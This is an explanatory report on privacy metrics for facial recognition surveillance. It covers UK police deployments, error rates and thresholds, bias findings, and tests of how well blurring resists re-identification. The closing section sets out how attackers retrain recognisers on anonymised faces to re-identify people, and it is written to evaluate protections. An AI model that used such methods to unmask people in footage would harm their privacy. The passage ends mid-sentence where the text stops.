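# Measuring privacy in surveillance systems: leakage metrics, perceived privacy and public trust

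## What a privacy metric measures in a surveillance system

A surveillance system consists of cameras or other sensors and the software that stores their data and detects, matches and searches for people in it. A privacy metric quantifies how well such a system protects those people's privacy. Most of these metrics come from computer science, where researchers work out what an attacker could learn from the data about who someone is, what they are like and where they have been. An attacker is anyone, including the operator of the cameras, who tries to learn more than the protection should allow, and the information they gain is the leakage. Social scientists instead ask the people on camera how exposed they feel and whether they trust the operator.

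*Technical Privacy Metrics* (Wagner and Eckhoff, 2018) describes more than eighty privacy measures from six fields, including databases, location services and genetics. Video surveillance is not one of the six, but the paper's classification scheme applies to it reasonably well, since a camera archive is both a database of people and a record of where they were.

### One passer-by, from camera to published clip

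British Transport Police, the force responsible for Britain's railways, started a pilot of live facial recognition in February 2026. According to the force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026), officers compile a watchlist of people they are looking for, mostly from custody photographs, before any commuters arrive. Software converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Every entry has nineteen fields, including name, date of birth, warning markers and type of crime, so a hacker could do harm with the watchlist alone.

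When a commuter walks into the station, a camera captures her face, her coat, her walk, the person beside her, the time and the place. The operator has all of this, and so does anybody who can see the screen. The software then detects the faces in the picture. Even from a detection record with no image attached, an insider can learn that somebody came through that entrance at 5.40 in the morning, and can identify her if only one person keeps those hours.

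The software then turns her face into a set of numbers called a template. A thief could not recognise her by looking at the numbers, but could compare them with other templates from the same software. Templates from different algorithms cannot be compared with each other. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* (RFR stands for retrospective facial recognition, the search of images after the event) says that if the algorithm changes, staff have to make new templates from the original images. The image therefore remains useful after its template is obsolete.

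The software then scores the similarity between her template and each one on the watchlist. A score above a set threshold, 0.64 in the railway pilot, sends an alert to an operator's laptop and to nearby officers' handheld devices. A trained operator compares the faces, and the officers decide whether to approach her. If the alert is right, the police have learned her identity, which is the system's purpose. If it is wrong, they may stop an innocent woman on a crowded concourse, where onlookers may suspect her.

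If no alert follows, the software deletes her template at once. After an alert, the force keeps the template for up to 24 hours. It keeps the video for up to 31 days, and an investigation or a complaint can extend either limit. According to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, the police also blur the faces of people who are not on the watchlist. But unless the operator blurs the stored copy too, anyone with access to the video and the software can recreate her template. While the force keeps the video, her protection depends on rules and passwords, so insiders are the main threat. *Privacy Risk Assessment* (Wagner and Boiten, 2018) gives the example of a hospital where a celebrity's arrival may be enough to lead a previously innocent member of staff to misuse patient records.

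If the Metropolitan Police later obtains the clip for an investigation, an officer can submit a still of her face, and the software returns the most similar images from the force's collection in ranked order. She need not be a suspect, because the policy also allows searches for victims, missing people and people with information relevant to a case. Her image can also be among those searched, in a temporary library that a senior officer approves for one investigation. The policy also provides for an "Unsolved Crime Cache" of unidentified faces, which the software would search again as new material arrives, once the force activates it. The force relies on a read-only log of searches to guard against misuse by its own staff, and it also logs queries of that log.

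Finally, someone may release the footage in a public appeal or as research data. The recipients then include her neighbours, who know the coat, and strangers with recognition software, some of whom may have retrained it on blurred faces. The Metropolitan Police policy treats a public appeal as likely to be more intrusive than a facial recognition search. That seems right, because the force can delete its own copy of the footage but not everyone else's.

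Wagner and Eckhoff sort data by how an attacker gets it, and the people described here fit their four categories fairly well. The recipient of a clip has published data. An onlooker has observable data, which only someone present at the time can get. An operator who collects video for one purpose and uses it for another has re-purposed data. The fourth category covers everything the attacker was never supposed to reach, for example by hacking or blackmail. An insider falls somewhere between the operator and the hacker.

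### Identity, traits and the meaning of "anonymous"

An attacker makes an identity inference by working out who a commuter is, and an attribute inference by working out her age, sex or health. An attribute inference does not require her name, so a system could hide every name and still reveal that the woman on platform 2 walks with a limp. Wagner and Eckhoff warn that a metric suited to one kind of inference may be useless for the other.

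A person can be identified without a name. Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* explains that the UK data regulator treats a person as identifiable if someone can single her out or link records about her. A camera network that recognises a woman as the same one it recorded yesterday has singled her out and linked two records of her.

Anonymisation means altering data so that nobody can identify the people in it. Blurring a face or replacing it with an artificial one is an attempt at anonymisation and may fail. Pseudonymisation means replacing the identifying part of the data with a code while somebody keeps the key that links the code to the person. Re-identification means matching a protected or unnamed record to the person it came from.

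Whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them, according to the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley puts it in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). William Fry's *The EDPB's anonymisation standard* summarises the court case behind this idea. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, sent coded survey responses to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The EU's top court held that coding can, depending on the circumstances, stop outsiders from identifying anyone. For the same reason, a station operator that keeps the original video cannot call its blurred copy anonymous in its own hands merely because a stranger could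 not identify anyone in it.

British regulators also describe the attacker. Their "motivated intruder" test, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, has organisations consider every practical means that someone determined to identify people would be reasonably likely to use. Careful engineers set up privacy tests in a similar way.

### Searching for a face

Much of that testing borrows its vocabulary from the evaluation of face recognition. *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) defines the gallery as the set of samples of people known to the system and the probe as the sample to be recognized. In a closed-set search, the person in the probe is certain to be in the gallery, and the question is "whose face is this?" In an open-set search, the person may not be in the gallery, so the question is "do we know this face?"

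Closed-set success is simple to state. The software ranks the gallery by similarity to the probe, and the rank-1 rate is the share of probes for which the right person comes top. An open-set search needs a threshold and two rates:

- The detection and identification rate is the share of probes of people in the gallery for which the right person comes top with a score at or above the threshold.
- The false alarm rate is the share of probes of people outside the gallery whose best score still reaches the threshold.

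Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so no single threshold gives the best value of each. Closed-set search is the special case with no outsiders and no threshold, so every top match counts, whatever its score.

The difference between closed-set and open-set search matters for privacy because a search always returns a top match, even for someone who is not enrolled. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that most academic research tests closed-set search, while real deployments also encounter people who are not enrolled. The railway pilot is open-set, since most commuters are not on any watchlist. A closed-set rank-1 rate describes an attacker who already knows that the target is one of, say, fifty employees, so quoting it for someone with a stolen clip and no idea where to start would overstate that person's chances.

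### The parts of a technical metric

Interpreting any technical metric requires five things: the data the attacker sees, what the attacker already knows, a secret, a measure of success, and a baseline. Suppose a company publishes a blurred clip of one worker entering a depot. The attacker is a colleague with photographs of all 50 employees, and the secret is which of them is in the clip. The measure of success is the share of such clips that the colleague attributes correctly. The baseline is the chance level, the success rate of blind guessing, which is 1/N for N equally likely people, or 2% here.

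Suppose a colleague who has the staff rota correctly names the person in 25% of clips. If the rota puts four people on each shift, guessing from the rota alone would also succeed 25% of the time, so the clips have added nothing. Compared with blind guessing, the same 25% would look like a serious leak, so the figure can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline.

Wagner and Eckhoff use slightly different headings for the inputs: the attacker's estimate, the attacker's resources, the true answer, prior knowledge (the rota, in this case) and parameters such as a threshold. They also ask whether the attacker:

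- sees the whole system or a part of it
- belongs to the organisation or attacks from outside
- only watches or also interferes
- can change tactics along the way

Testing against a weak attacker makes a protection look better than it is, and comparing two protections requires testing both against the same attacker.

Their main classification goes by output, the property that the number expresses. It has eight headings, which the table applies to a camera system.

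| Output | What it expresses about a camera system | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How unsure the attacker remains about who is in a clip | An unsure attacker can still guess right |
| Information gain or loss | How much the clip adds to what the attacker knew | A plain count of leaked facts ignores how sensitive each one is |
| Data similarity | How many people in the released data look alike | Outside knowledge can separate them again |
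| Indistinguishability | Whether the attacker can tell two possibilities apart, such as a person's presence and absence | The answer is usually yes or no, with no degrees between |
| Success probability | How often the attacker names the right person | A low average can hide one person whom the attacker always finds |
| Error | How far the attacker's estimate lies from the truth, for example in metres | Only a tester who knows the truth can compute it |
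| Time | How long the attacker needs to succeed, or can follow someone before losing the trail | More time means better privacy in one version and worse in the other |
| Accuracy or precision | How narrow the estimate is: a station, or one platform | A precise estimate can be wrong |

Wagner and Eckhoff recommend using several outputs at once, and reporting the worst case and the spread as well as the average, because each metric measures something researchers assume goes along with privacy, not privacy itself. They also noticed that researchers who publish attacks tend to choose success, error and time, while those who publish protections tend to choose similarity, indistinguishability and precision, with each group picking the measures that make its own work look good.

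### Concern, perceived privacy, acceptance and trust

None of the eighty-odd metrics measures what the commuter thinks. Wagner and Eckhoff left attitudes and perceptions out of their survey, and consider it an open question how to combine them with technical measures, or whether doing so is useful. Four quantities on the social side are easily confused.

Concern is worry about what may happen to one's data, and a person can be very concerned without having a particular camera in mind. Perceived privacy is how protected or exposed someone feels in a given setting, regardless of the technical leakage. Acceptance is approval of a particular use, so the same person may accept a search for a missing child and reject a search for fare dodgers. Trust is the expectation that an operator will act responsibly, and people place it in the police force or company more than in the camera.

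A person's actual privacy, sense of privacy and approval of surveillance can easily be at odds. One commuter might read the sign at the entrance and feel exposed, but approve of the scan because she wants dangerous people caught. Another might feel private because he missed the sign. A survey of trust in the police would miss both reactions. On its assessment form, British Transport Police ticked the box for "invisible processing", meaning that people would not know the force had their data.

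Officials also guess how much privacy people expect. British Transport Police justifies its choice of locations partly by arguing that people already expect little privacy in stations full of cameras. The Metropolitan Police sorts images into five levels according to how much privacy their subjects would expect. The lowest level includes compliant custody photographs, and the highest includes pictures that people gave to a business without imagining that the police might see them. These judgements may be sensible, but they are claims about what the public thinks, so checking them means asking the public.

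### Why one camera has no single privacy score

A surveillance system's privacy score depends on its purpose, because the purpose determines what information should stay secret. For example, a camera at a station entrance might store video with blurred faces. If its purpose is to count passengers, any identification is leakage. If its purpose is to find wanted people, identifying a wanted person is the intended result, and leakage is what the operator learns about everybody else. The same recording could therefore get a different score in each case.

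A privacy metric has to specify who the attacker is. A stranger with the blurred clip may learn nothing, a colleague who knows the rota may need only the time stamp to identify the person, and an insider who can open the original file can bypass the blur. A score averaged across all three would not accurately describe how much any one of them could learn.

Even when the purpose and attacker are fixed, the choice of output can change the conclusion. Wagner and Eckhoff repeat an example from earlier critics of entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. One kind of blur leaves the attacker with 20 equally likely candidates. Another leaves 101 candidates, one with a probability of one half and the other hundred sharing the rest equally. Both have an entropy of 4.32 bits, so by that measure they protect equally well. But an attacker who guesses the most likely candidate is right one time in twenty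 with the first blur and half the time with the second.

Organisations often get round these difficulties by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Wagner and Boiten object that such ratings give only an order, and that multiplication has no defined meaning on a scale of that kind. For example, a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores 10, while one with likelihood 4 and impact 3 scores 12. If the top level is relabelled 8 instead of 5, the order of the levels stays the same, but the first risk now scores 16 and the second still scores 12, so their ranking reverses. British Transport Police uses a five-point scale for the expected intrusion into privacy when officers want to add an unidentified face to the watchlist. The scale is suitable for ranking cases, but multiplying its ratings by another score would create the same problem.

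Wagner and Boiten would keep the components of privacy risk separate: how many people a violation affects, how sensitive the data are, how far the treatment departs from what people expect, what harm follows, and how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed. They add that any figure calculated today is a lower bound, because new data and better software can increase the risk and seldom reduce it. A system's purposes can also expand. British Transport Police excluded missing people from its pilot, but the same assessment lists including them as a future ambition.

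## How identifiable people are in unprotected footage

To judge how much a blur protects a commuter, a tester needs to know how easily someone could identify her in the unblurred footage. That depends on how much detail the camera records, how accurate the face recognition software is, how many people it compares her with, and how similar two faces must be before it reports a match.

### Pixel density

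Engineers measure detail as pixel density, the number of pixels that cover one metre of the scene at the spot where a person stands. A two-megapixel camera typically produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide. If the picture covers a passage 8 metres wide, each metre gets 240 pixels and a face about 16 centimetres wide gets about 38. Zooming in until the picture covers 4 metres doubles both numbers.

The CCTV standard IEC 62676-4 links each pixel density to a task. Its 2014 edition had classes such as detect, observe, recognise and identify, and some planning tools still use those names. "Identify" meant 250 pixels per metre, according to Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4*. According to SAVE's *A milestone for video security*, a Swiss industry article, the drafters wrongly assumed that a viewer could identify beyond doubt anyone whose body filled the height of an analogue monitor.

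The current edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), dates from October 2025. The camera maker's white paper Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025) lists its seven classes:

| Class | Pixels per metre | Pixels across a face | What a human viewer can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | 3 | Whether something is moving |
| Outline | 40 | 6 | Its outline and direction |
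| Discern | 80 | 12 | Whether it is a person, a vehicle or an animal |
| Perceive | 125 | 20 | Movements, but no personal characteristics |
| Characterize | 250 | 40 | Type of person, gait and behaviour |
| Validate | 500 | 80 | Whether this is a known person |
| Scrutinize | 1,500 | 240 | Who it is, with high certainty |

The pixel density considered sufficient to identify a stranger in 2014 is now considered sufficient only to describe one. Identifying a stranger with high certainty takes six times that density, which a two-megapixel camera reaches only across a strip about 1.3 metres wide, roughly the width of a doorway.

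An operator who only wants to count passengers could sensibly choose a low class, but that does not guarantee privacy. Axis warns that light, optics and compression can make a picture better or worse than its density suggests, and that the classes apply only to human viewers. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) puts the typical requirement for software at between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. Adults' eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so this is roughly 320 to 1,600 pixels per metre. Some software can therefore work with less detail than the standard expects a person to need to verify someone they know, and a colleague who recognises the commuter's coat may need even less.

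### Misses, false positives and the match threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, uses two error rates for searches of a gallery. NIST (2021) writes them with their conditions in brackets, because the rates change when the conditions do:

- The false negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person.
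- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody anyway.

N is the number of people in the gallery, R is the number of candidates that someone examines, and T is the match threshold, the similarity score below which the software discards a candidate. With a live camera, R is 1 because only the best match can raise an alert. The false negative rate is then 100% minus the detection and identification rate, and the false positive rate is the same as the false alarm rate. British police forces use the terms "true recognition rate" and "false alert rate".

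A detective searching after the event may set no threshold. The software then returns candidates for every face, whether or not the person is in the gallery, so the false positive rate is 100% and a human has to discard the wrong candidates by eye.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives detailed figures on how the threshold affects the rates of misses and false alerts. In 2022, 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times, among the ordinary crowd. The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, later ran the saved video through Corsight's software against a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. It added the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist to count misses, and removed them to count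 false alerts, since any match would then be wrong.

| Threshold | Volunteers missed | False positive rate, 180,000 images (measured) | 18,000 images (expected) | 1,800 images (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.2% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 10.7% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
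| 63 | 16.9% | none seen | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false positives, while misses increase much more slowly. The threshold is on Corsight's scale, so it cannot be compared directly with the railway pilot's 0.64, which is a score from another company's software.

The last two columns come from a scaling rule. If each comparison with a wrong face has a small probability p of reaching the threshold, the probability of at least one false match in a list of N images is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when that product is small. A list one-tenth as long therefore produces about a tenth of the false alerts, and the laboratory treats the miss rate as unchanged. At threshold 55, p is about 1 in 100 million. A gallery of 12 million would then produce a false match in roughly one search in nine, so an operator with a gallery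 that large would have to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, states in its guidance *Key performance metrics* (2022) that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass and "to a lesser extent" on the size of the watchlist. Under the laboratory's rule, however, doubling either one doubles the expected number of false alerts.

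### What the tests have found

Leading facial recognition software makes few mistakes with good photographs. Ritchie and Gray report in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* that the top 16 algorithms in NIST's ranking each miss fewer than 1% of enrolled people when the false positive rate is fixed at 0.3%. Fixing that rate makes the comparison fair, because each vendor scores matches on its own scale. NIST's largest test uses a gallery of 12 million people, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the vendor that came first in it. IDEMIA made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than it did with its 2025 entry.

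Even in these tests, some of the errors came from the test data. In 2021 NIST removed profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs of pictures on walls from its mugshot tests, and every algorithm's miss rate fell.

Face recognition accuracy on mugshots and visa photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on footage from a camera above a concourse, and the College of Policing advises forces to test their own software on realistic footage as well. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software, set at threshold 55, recognised volunteers on the watchlist on 89% of their walks. The figure ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, a wider spread than between most demographic groups. Conditions favoured recognition, because the weather was sunny and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they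 approached the camera, but 89% is still a reasonable baseline for unprotected street video. Testers usually measure how much blurring improves privacy over such a baseline by reporting the rank-1 rate on the blurred images.

Among the volunteers, the false positive rate at threshold 50 with the full list was 2.67% for Black women, 0.59% for Black men and zero for white women and white men. The laboratory calls a setting inequitable if a statistically significant difference between groups matters in practice, for instance because it pushes one group above the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. Threshold 50 is therefore inequitable with a watchlist of 18,000, where the expected rate for Black women is 0.267%, but not with one of 1,800, where it is 0.027%, even though the ratio between the groups is the same in both cases.

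At threshold 55 the differences were no longer statistically significant, but only three volunteers had any false alerts, which is too few to reveal much. The group averages imply that an Asian man and a Black man each set off one false alert, and that one Black woman set off the other five, on about half of her walks. This affects how to read "1 in 57,000", because a shorter watchlist is less likely to include her lookalike, but if it does, she could still set off an alert about every other time she walks past.

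The laboratory's watchlist held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces. Real watchlists may not be balanced this way, and the laboratory notes that their make-up can affect who receives false alerts. NIST's tests also find slightly higher false positive rates for non-white faces, though Ritchie and Gray put these rates below 0.5% for the leading algorithms.

Older software in police use did much worse. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that the National Physical Laboratory found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people in searches of the Police National Database, which holds custody images. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, those figures apply to a lower threshold setting, and the Home Office has since bought an algorithm that showed no statistically significant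 bias. But Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that police forces had pressed to use the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly wrong alerts

Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software misses 10% of wanted people and has a false positive rate of 0.3%, the rate in the NIST comparison. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 150 of the other 49,980, so 11% of its about 168 alerts are correct.

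The software in this example is working correctly, but wanted people are so rare that false alerts on a small fraction of everyone else outnumber the correct alerts. If only two wanted people pass, about 1% of the alerts are right. A force that met the College of Policing's limit of 0.1% would still get about 50 false alerts with 20 wanted people, and only 26% of all its alerts would be right.

Forces can do much better by setting a high threshold. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 (99.5%) were true at a threshold of 0.6. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the force's false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. Both percentages reflect the same ten false alerts, but the first is calculated from all alerts and the second from all faces scanned.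 Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were from Black ethnic backgrounds, though the force considers the sample too small to be significant. Whether eight is disproportionate depends on the makeup of the crowd and the watchlist.

### Who is harmed by each error

A false alert can embarrass an innocent person in public and also reduce her privacy, because the easiest way for her to end the stop is to prove who she is, when until then she was anonymous. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the error can also affect the person on the watchlist, whom the police may wrongly record as having been there. POST reports that retrospective software was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

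When police miss a match, the wanted person walks on and the police learn nothing new about them. The miss may matter a great deal to a crime victim, but it is a failure of policing rather than a loss of privacy. This is why the laboratory considers false alerts the more serious error for the people on camera. If an unauthorised attacker such as a stalker runs a stolen clip through recognition software, however, each miss protects the target, and the 89% identification rate measures leakage.

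Operators catch some false alerts before they cause harm, so British Transport Police's policy requires two false alert rates, one for the software alone and one after an operator has dismissed the alerts that look wrong. The rate after review better reflects how many people officers might wrongly approach, while the software's own rate shows how much depends on the operator's judgement. That judgement is not very reliable. Ritchie and Gray cite two standard tests in which people compared pairs of faces and got as many as a third wrong.

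### The railway pilot

The British Transport Police pilot had a very low false alert rate. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026) reports 18 deployments between February and July, which took nearly 100 hours of officers' time and cost about £321,000. The cameras scanned more than half a million faces and raised one alert, which identified the wrong person. The false alert rate was about 0.0002%, lower than the Metropolitan Police's rate and 1/500 of the 0.1% limit.

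British Transport Police told Jaffer (2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*) in August that no alert had led to a confirmed match and that it had deliberately set a high threshold to reduce misidentification. Officers made 13 arrests during the deployments, none because of a facial match. In its answers to the public, the force calls 0.64 a "confidence threshold", which a reader could easily take to mean that the software is 64% sure. The number is a similarity score, and the probability that an alert is right also depends on the crowd. On accuracy, the force cites the Metropolitan Police's experience of about 1 wrong recognition in 230,000, which comes from different places and a different watchlist.

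If the railway cameras had produced correct alerts at the same rate as the Metropolitan Police's deployments, they would have produced over 300 from half a million faces. They produced none, perhaps because nobody on the watchlist passed, because those who did had their faces turned away, or because the threshold was too strict. The false alert rate does not show which explanation is right, because it leaves out everyone the software failed to flag. A true recognition rate would help, but a police force can measure it only by putting volunteers on a test list and sending them past the cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory did.

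There is a little evidence that the threshold was not the whole reason. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes an immigration enforcement trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, where the Home Office used the same 0.64 threshold and got one arrest or other disposal from about 7,500 faces. This is a single case, but it suggests that few people on the railway watchlist, which was limited to people of interest to the transport force, passed through those stations.

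### Scans per arrest and retention time

Neither error rate counts the people whom the software scanned and correctly did not flag. Surrey Police's *Surrey Register of Deployments* records a deployment in Epsom in March 2026 in which the cameras scanned 16,058 faces and raised no alerts. The false alert rate was 0.00%, as it would have been for any number of faces scanned without an alert.

The number of faces scanned per arrest that followed from an alert is a simple measure of how many people a force searches for each result. The table uses the London figures above, the Essex totals in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) and two days of figures from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

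| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 962 | over 3,100 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 |
| Manchester city centre, 12 December 2025 | 40,766 | 1 | 40,766 |
| Manchester city centre, 5 January 2026 | 7,397 | 3 | about 2,500 |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | no arrests |

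The two days in Manchester differ by a factor of 16 with watchlists of almost the same size, so a figure from one deployment means little. The measure also counts scans rather than people, so a commuter who passes twice may count twice. It gives an arrest for theft the same weight as one for rape, so a force could improve its figure by adding minor offenders to the watchlist, which would make the system more intrusive. It also leaves out alerts that led to something other than an arrest, as 12 did on the December day in Manchester. It is most useful next to the total number of faces scanned by UK police, which rose from 4.7 million in 2024 to 8.6 million in 2025, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

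Exposure also depends on how long footage is kept. Multiplying the number of faces scanned by the days they are stored gives a rough measure of it. In the railway pilot, half a million faces and the 31-day limit for video give up to 15.5 million face-days. Cutting retention to one week would reduce that by more than three quarters without changing either error rate.

On its page about the pilot, British Transport Police tells the public that it immediately deletes images of people who are not on the watchlist, but keeps CCTV footage for 31 days. The policy classes this footage as "not biometric data". That distinction may hold legally, but the footage still shows people's faces. The policy also lets the force keep footage beyond 31 days for an approved programme of testing if it completes a data protection assessment and arranges to inform the people recorded.

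## Re-identification attacks on anonymised footage

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, software recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks past a police camera. Blurring the video should lower that figure. To find out by how much, researchers act as attackers, trying to match the blurred images to the people in them and counting the successes. A weak attack makes almost any blur look effective, so much of the debate in this field is about how strong the attack should be.

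### The steps of a test

Suppose a tester has about 20 photographs of each of 10,000 people and wants to know how well a blur protects them.

1. The tester sets aside 1,000 people for the test and keeps the other 9,000 for training. Nobody belongs to both groups, because a recogniser that had met the test people in training could succeed from memory.
2. The tester blurs the photographs of both groups with the same software and settings, and keeps the clear originals.
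3. The tester trains a recogniser on the 9,000, so that it learns which features distinguish one person from another. A naive attacker uses the clear photographs, or downloads a recogniser that somebody else trained on clear photographs. An informed attacker trains or retrains it on the blurred ones.
4. The tester enrols a gallery, which holds some photographs of each of the 1,000 test people with their names.
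5. The tester searches the gallery with the remaining photographs of the same people, blurred. For each of these probes, the recogniser ranks the gallery by similarity.
6. The tester works out the success rate and compares it with the rate for clear probes and with the chance level.

The gallery can hold clear or blurred photographs, depending on the situation the tester wants to model. For example, a colleague comparing a blurred clip with staff portraits has a clear gallery, while someone checking whether the same woman appears in two blurred clips has a blurred one.

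The most common score, the rank-1 rate, counts only the top match. An attacker who wants to collect every appearance of a person in an archive also needs the matches further down the list, which mean average precision takes into account. Suppose the gallery holds three photographs of the woman in the probe, and the recogniser ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th. At each of those positions, the tester calculates the share of the list so far that shows her, which gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The average of the three, (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72, is the average precision of that search. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all probes.

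Some testers compare pairs of images instead of searching a gallery. They collect pairs that show the same person, one image protected and one clear, and pairs that show different people. They set the threshold so that only a small, fixed share of the different-person pairs reach it, such as 1 in 1,000. This share is the false match rate, and the true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that reach the same threshold. A recogniser that had learnt nothing would accept both kinds of pair equally often, so by chance the true match rate would equal the false match rate. A true match rate of 15% at a false match rate of 0.1% is therefore 150 times chance.

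A false match rate applies to a single comparison, but a search involves many. Under the scaling rule for watchlists, if the false match rate is 1 in 1,000, a search of 1,000 strangers' photographs produces at least one false match about 63% of the time.

Papers on face replacement often report only the average similarity between original and anonymised faces, which is a weaker measure than any of these scores. Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, compared the templates of the two faces using recognisers trained on clear images. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.21 for their own method and between 0.03 and 0.48 for eight others. These averages rank the methods, but they do not show how many people an attacker would find, which also depends on how similar strangers' faces score and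 how much individual scores vary. Scores for their own method varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If they follow a bell curve, about one in twenty faces that the method anonymised stayed at least as close to the original as the average face from the worst method.

### Why a rate needs its chance level

Blind guessing among 1,000 equally likely people succeeds 0.1% of the time. A rank-1 rate of 30% is 300 times that, so the protected images must still hold a great deal of information about identity. The same 30% is only 3 times chance among 10 people, where blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

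Reporting an attack's success as a multiple of chance can also mislead. The highest possible multiple depends on the size of the gallery, and among 10 people even a perfect attacker reaches only 10 times chance. If an attack identifies 30% of people in both a small and a large gallery, the multiple is higher in the large one, but each person has the same probability of being found, which is likely what they care about. It is sensible to report the identification rate together with the number of people, the chance level and the rate on clear images.

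The formula 1/N also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be the top match. If one regular commuter accounts for 50 of the 1,000 images in a gallery, a recogniser that ranked the images at random would put her on top 5% of the time. Using 0.1% as her chance level would therefore overstate the attacker's skill.

### k-Same and parrot recognition

In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003; journal version 2005) wanted to let camera owners share video without the recipients running face recognition on it. In their experiments, recognition software could still identify faces after obvious remedies such as covering the eyes and nose, averaging blocks of pixels, or reducing the picture to pure black and white.

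Their alternative, k-Same, starts from a set with one photograph per person. The algorithm picks a face, finds the k − 1 most similar faces and averages all k. It replaces each original with the average, removes those k people from the set and repeats the process with another face. With 200 people and k = 10, the released set contains 20 different faces, each appearing ten times.

The k-Same method replaces the faces of k people with identical copies of a single face, so nothing in the image distinguishes one of the k from another. This proves that no recogniser, including any invented later, can name the right person with a probability better than 1/k. Blacking out every face would be safer, but k-Same keeps something that looks like a face, and it limits distortion by grouping similar people.

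Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) point out in *Fantômas* that the guarantee assumes a single image per person and no later additions to the set. Surveillance footage meets neither condition, because a camera records a commuter in hundreds of frames and records new people every minute. If the algorithm averaged her with different people in different frames, an attacker who could link the frames could identify her by finding the one person common to all the groups.

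The other lasting idea from this work is the informed attacker. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) credits Newton and colleagues with distinguishing naive recognition, in which the attacker learns from clear photographs, from "parrot" recognition, in which the attacker learns from photographs anonymised in the same way as the protected ones. Parrot recognition helps the attacker because a blur changes the same face in much the same way each time, so two blurred photographs of one woman still look more alike than blurred photographs of two different women. Researchers on voice anonymisation later divided informed attackers into those who know only the method and those who also know its exact settings.

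Hanisch and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on anonymising faces, voices, gait and other bodily data. Only 8 trained the attacker on anonymised data, and only 12 used more than one recognition system. One considered whether an attacker could undo the anonymisation, but only in theory.

### Naive and retrained attackers compared

Hanisch and colleagues attribute this to the fact that researchers took their tests from face recognition. A hard face recognition test has thousands of similar-looking people and poor photographs, but those conditions make it easy to hide someone. Anonymisation is harder to achieve when there are few people, they look different from one another, and the attacker knows the method.

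The experiment used two collections of photographs from the web, with 1,000 people from each for testing and another 9,000 for training. Each person had between 8 and 20 photographs. Three-quarters of each test person's photographs went into the gallery and the rest served as probes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time.

They gave anonymised galleries to six ready-made recognisers to learn from. Four used modern neural networks and two were of an older or simpler kind. For a seventh, they took ArcFace, a widely used neural network, and also retrained its core on the anonymised photographs of the 9,000. All seven attacks took account of the anonymisation, but only the last used a network that had been retrained on anonymised faces to tell people apart.

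With the six ready-made recognisers, accuracy stayed below 30% for nine of the ten anonymisation methods. The exception was Fawkes, which makes tiny changes to a photograph in order to mislead recognition software while the person stays recognisable to the eye. The retrained recogniser did far better:

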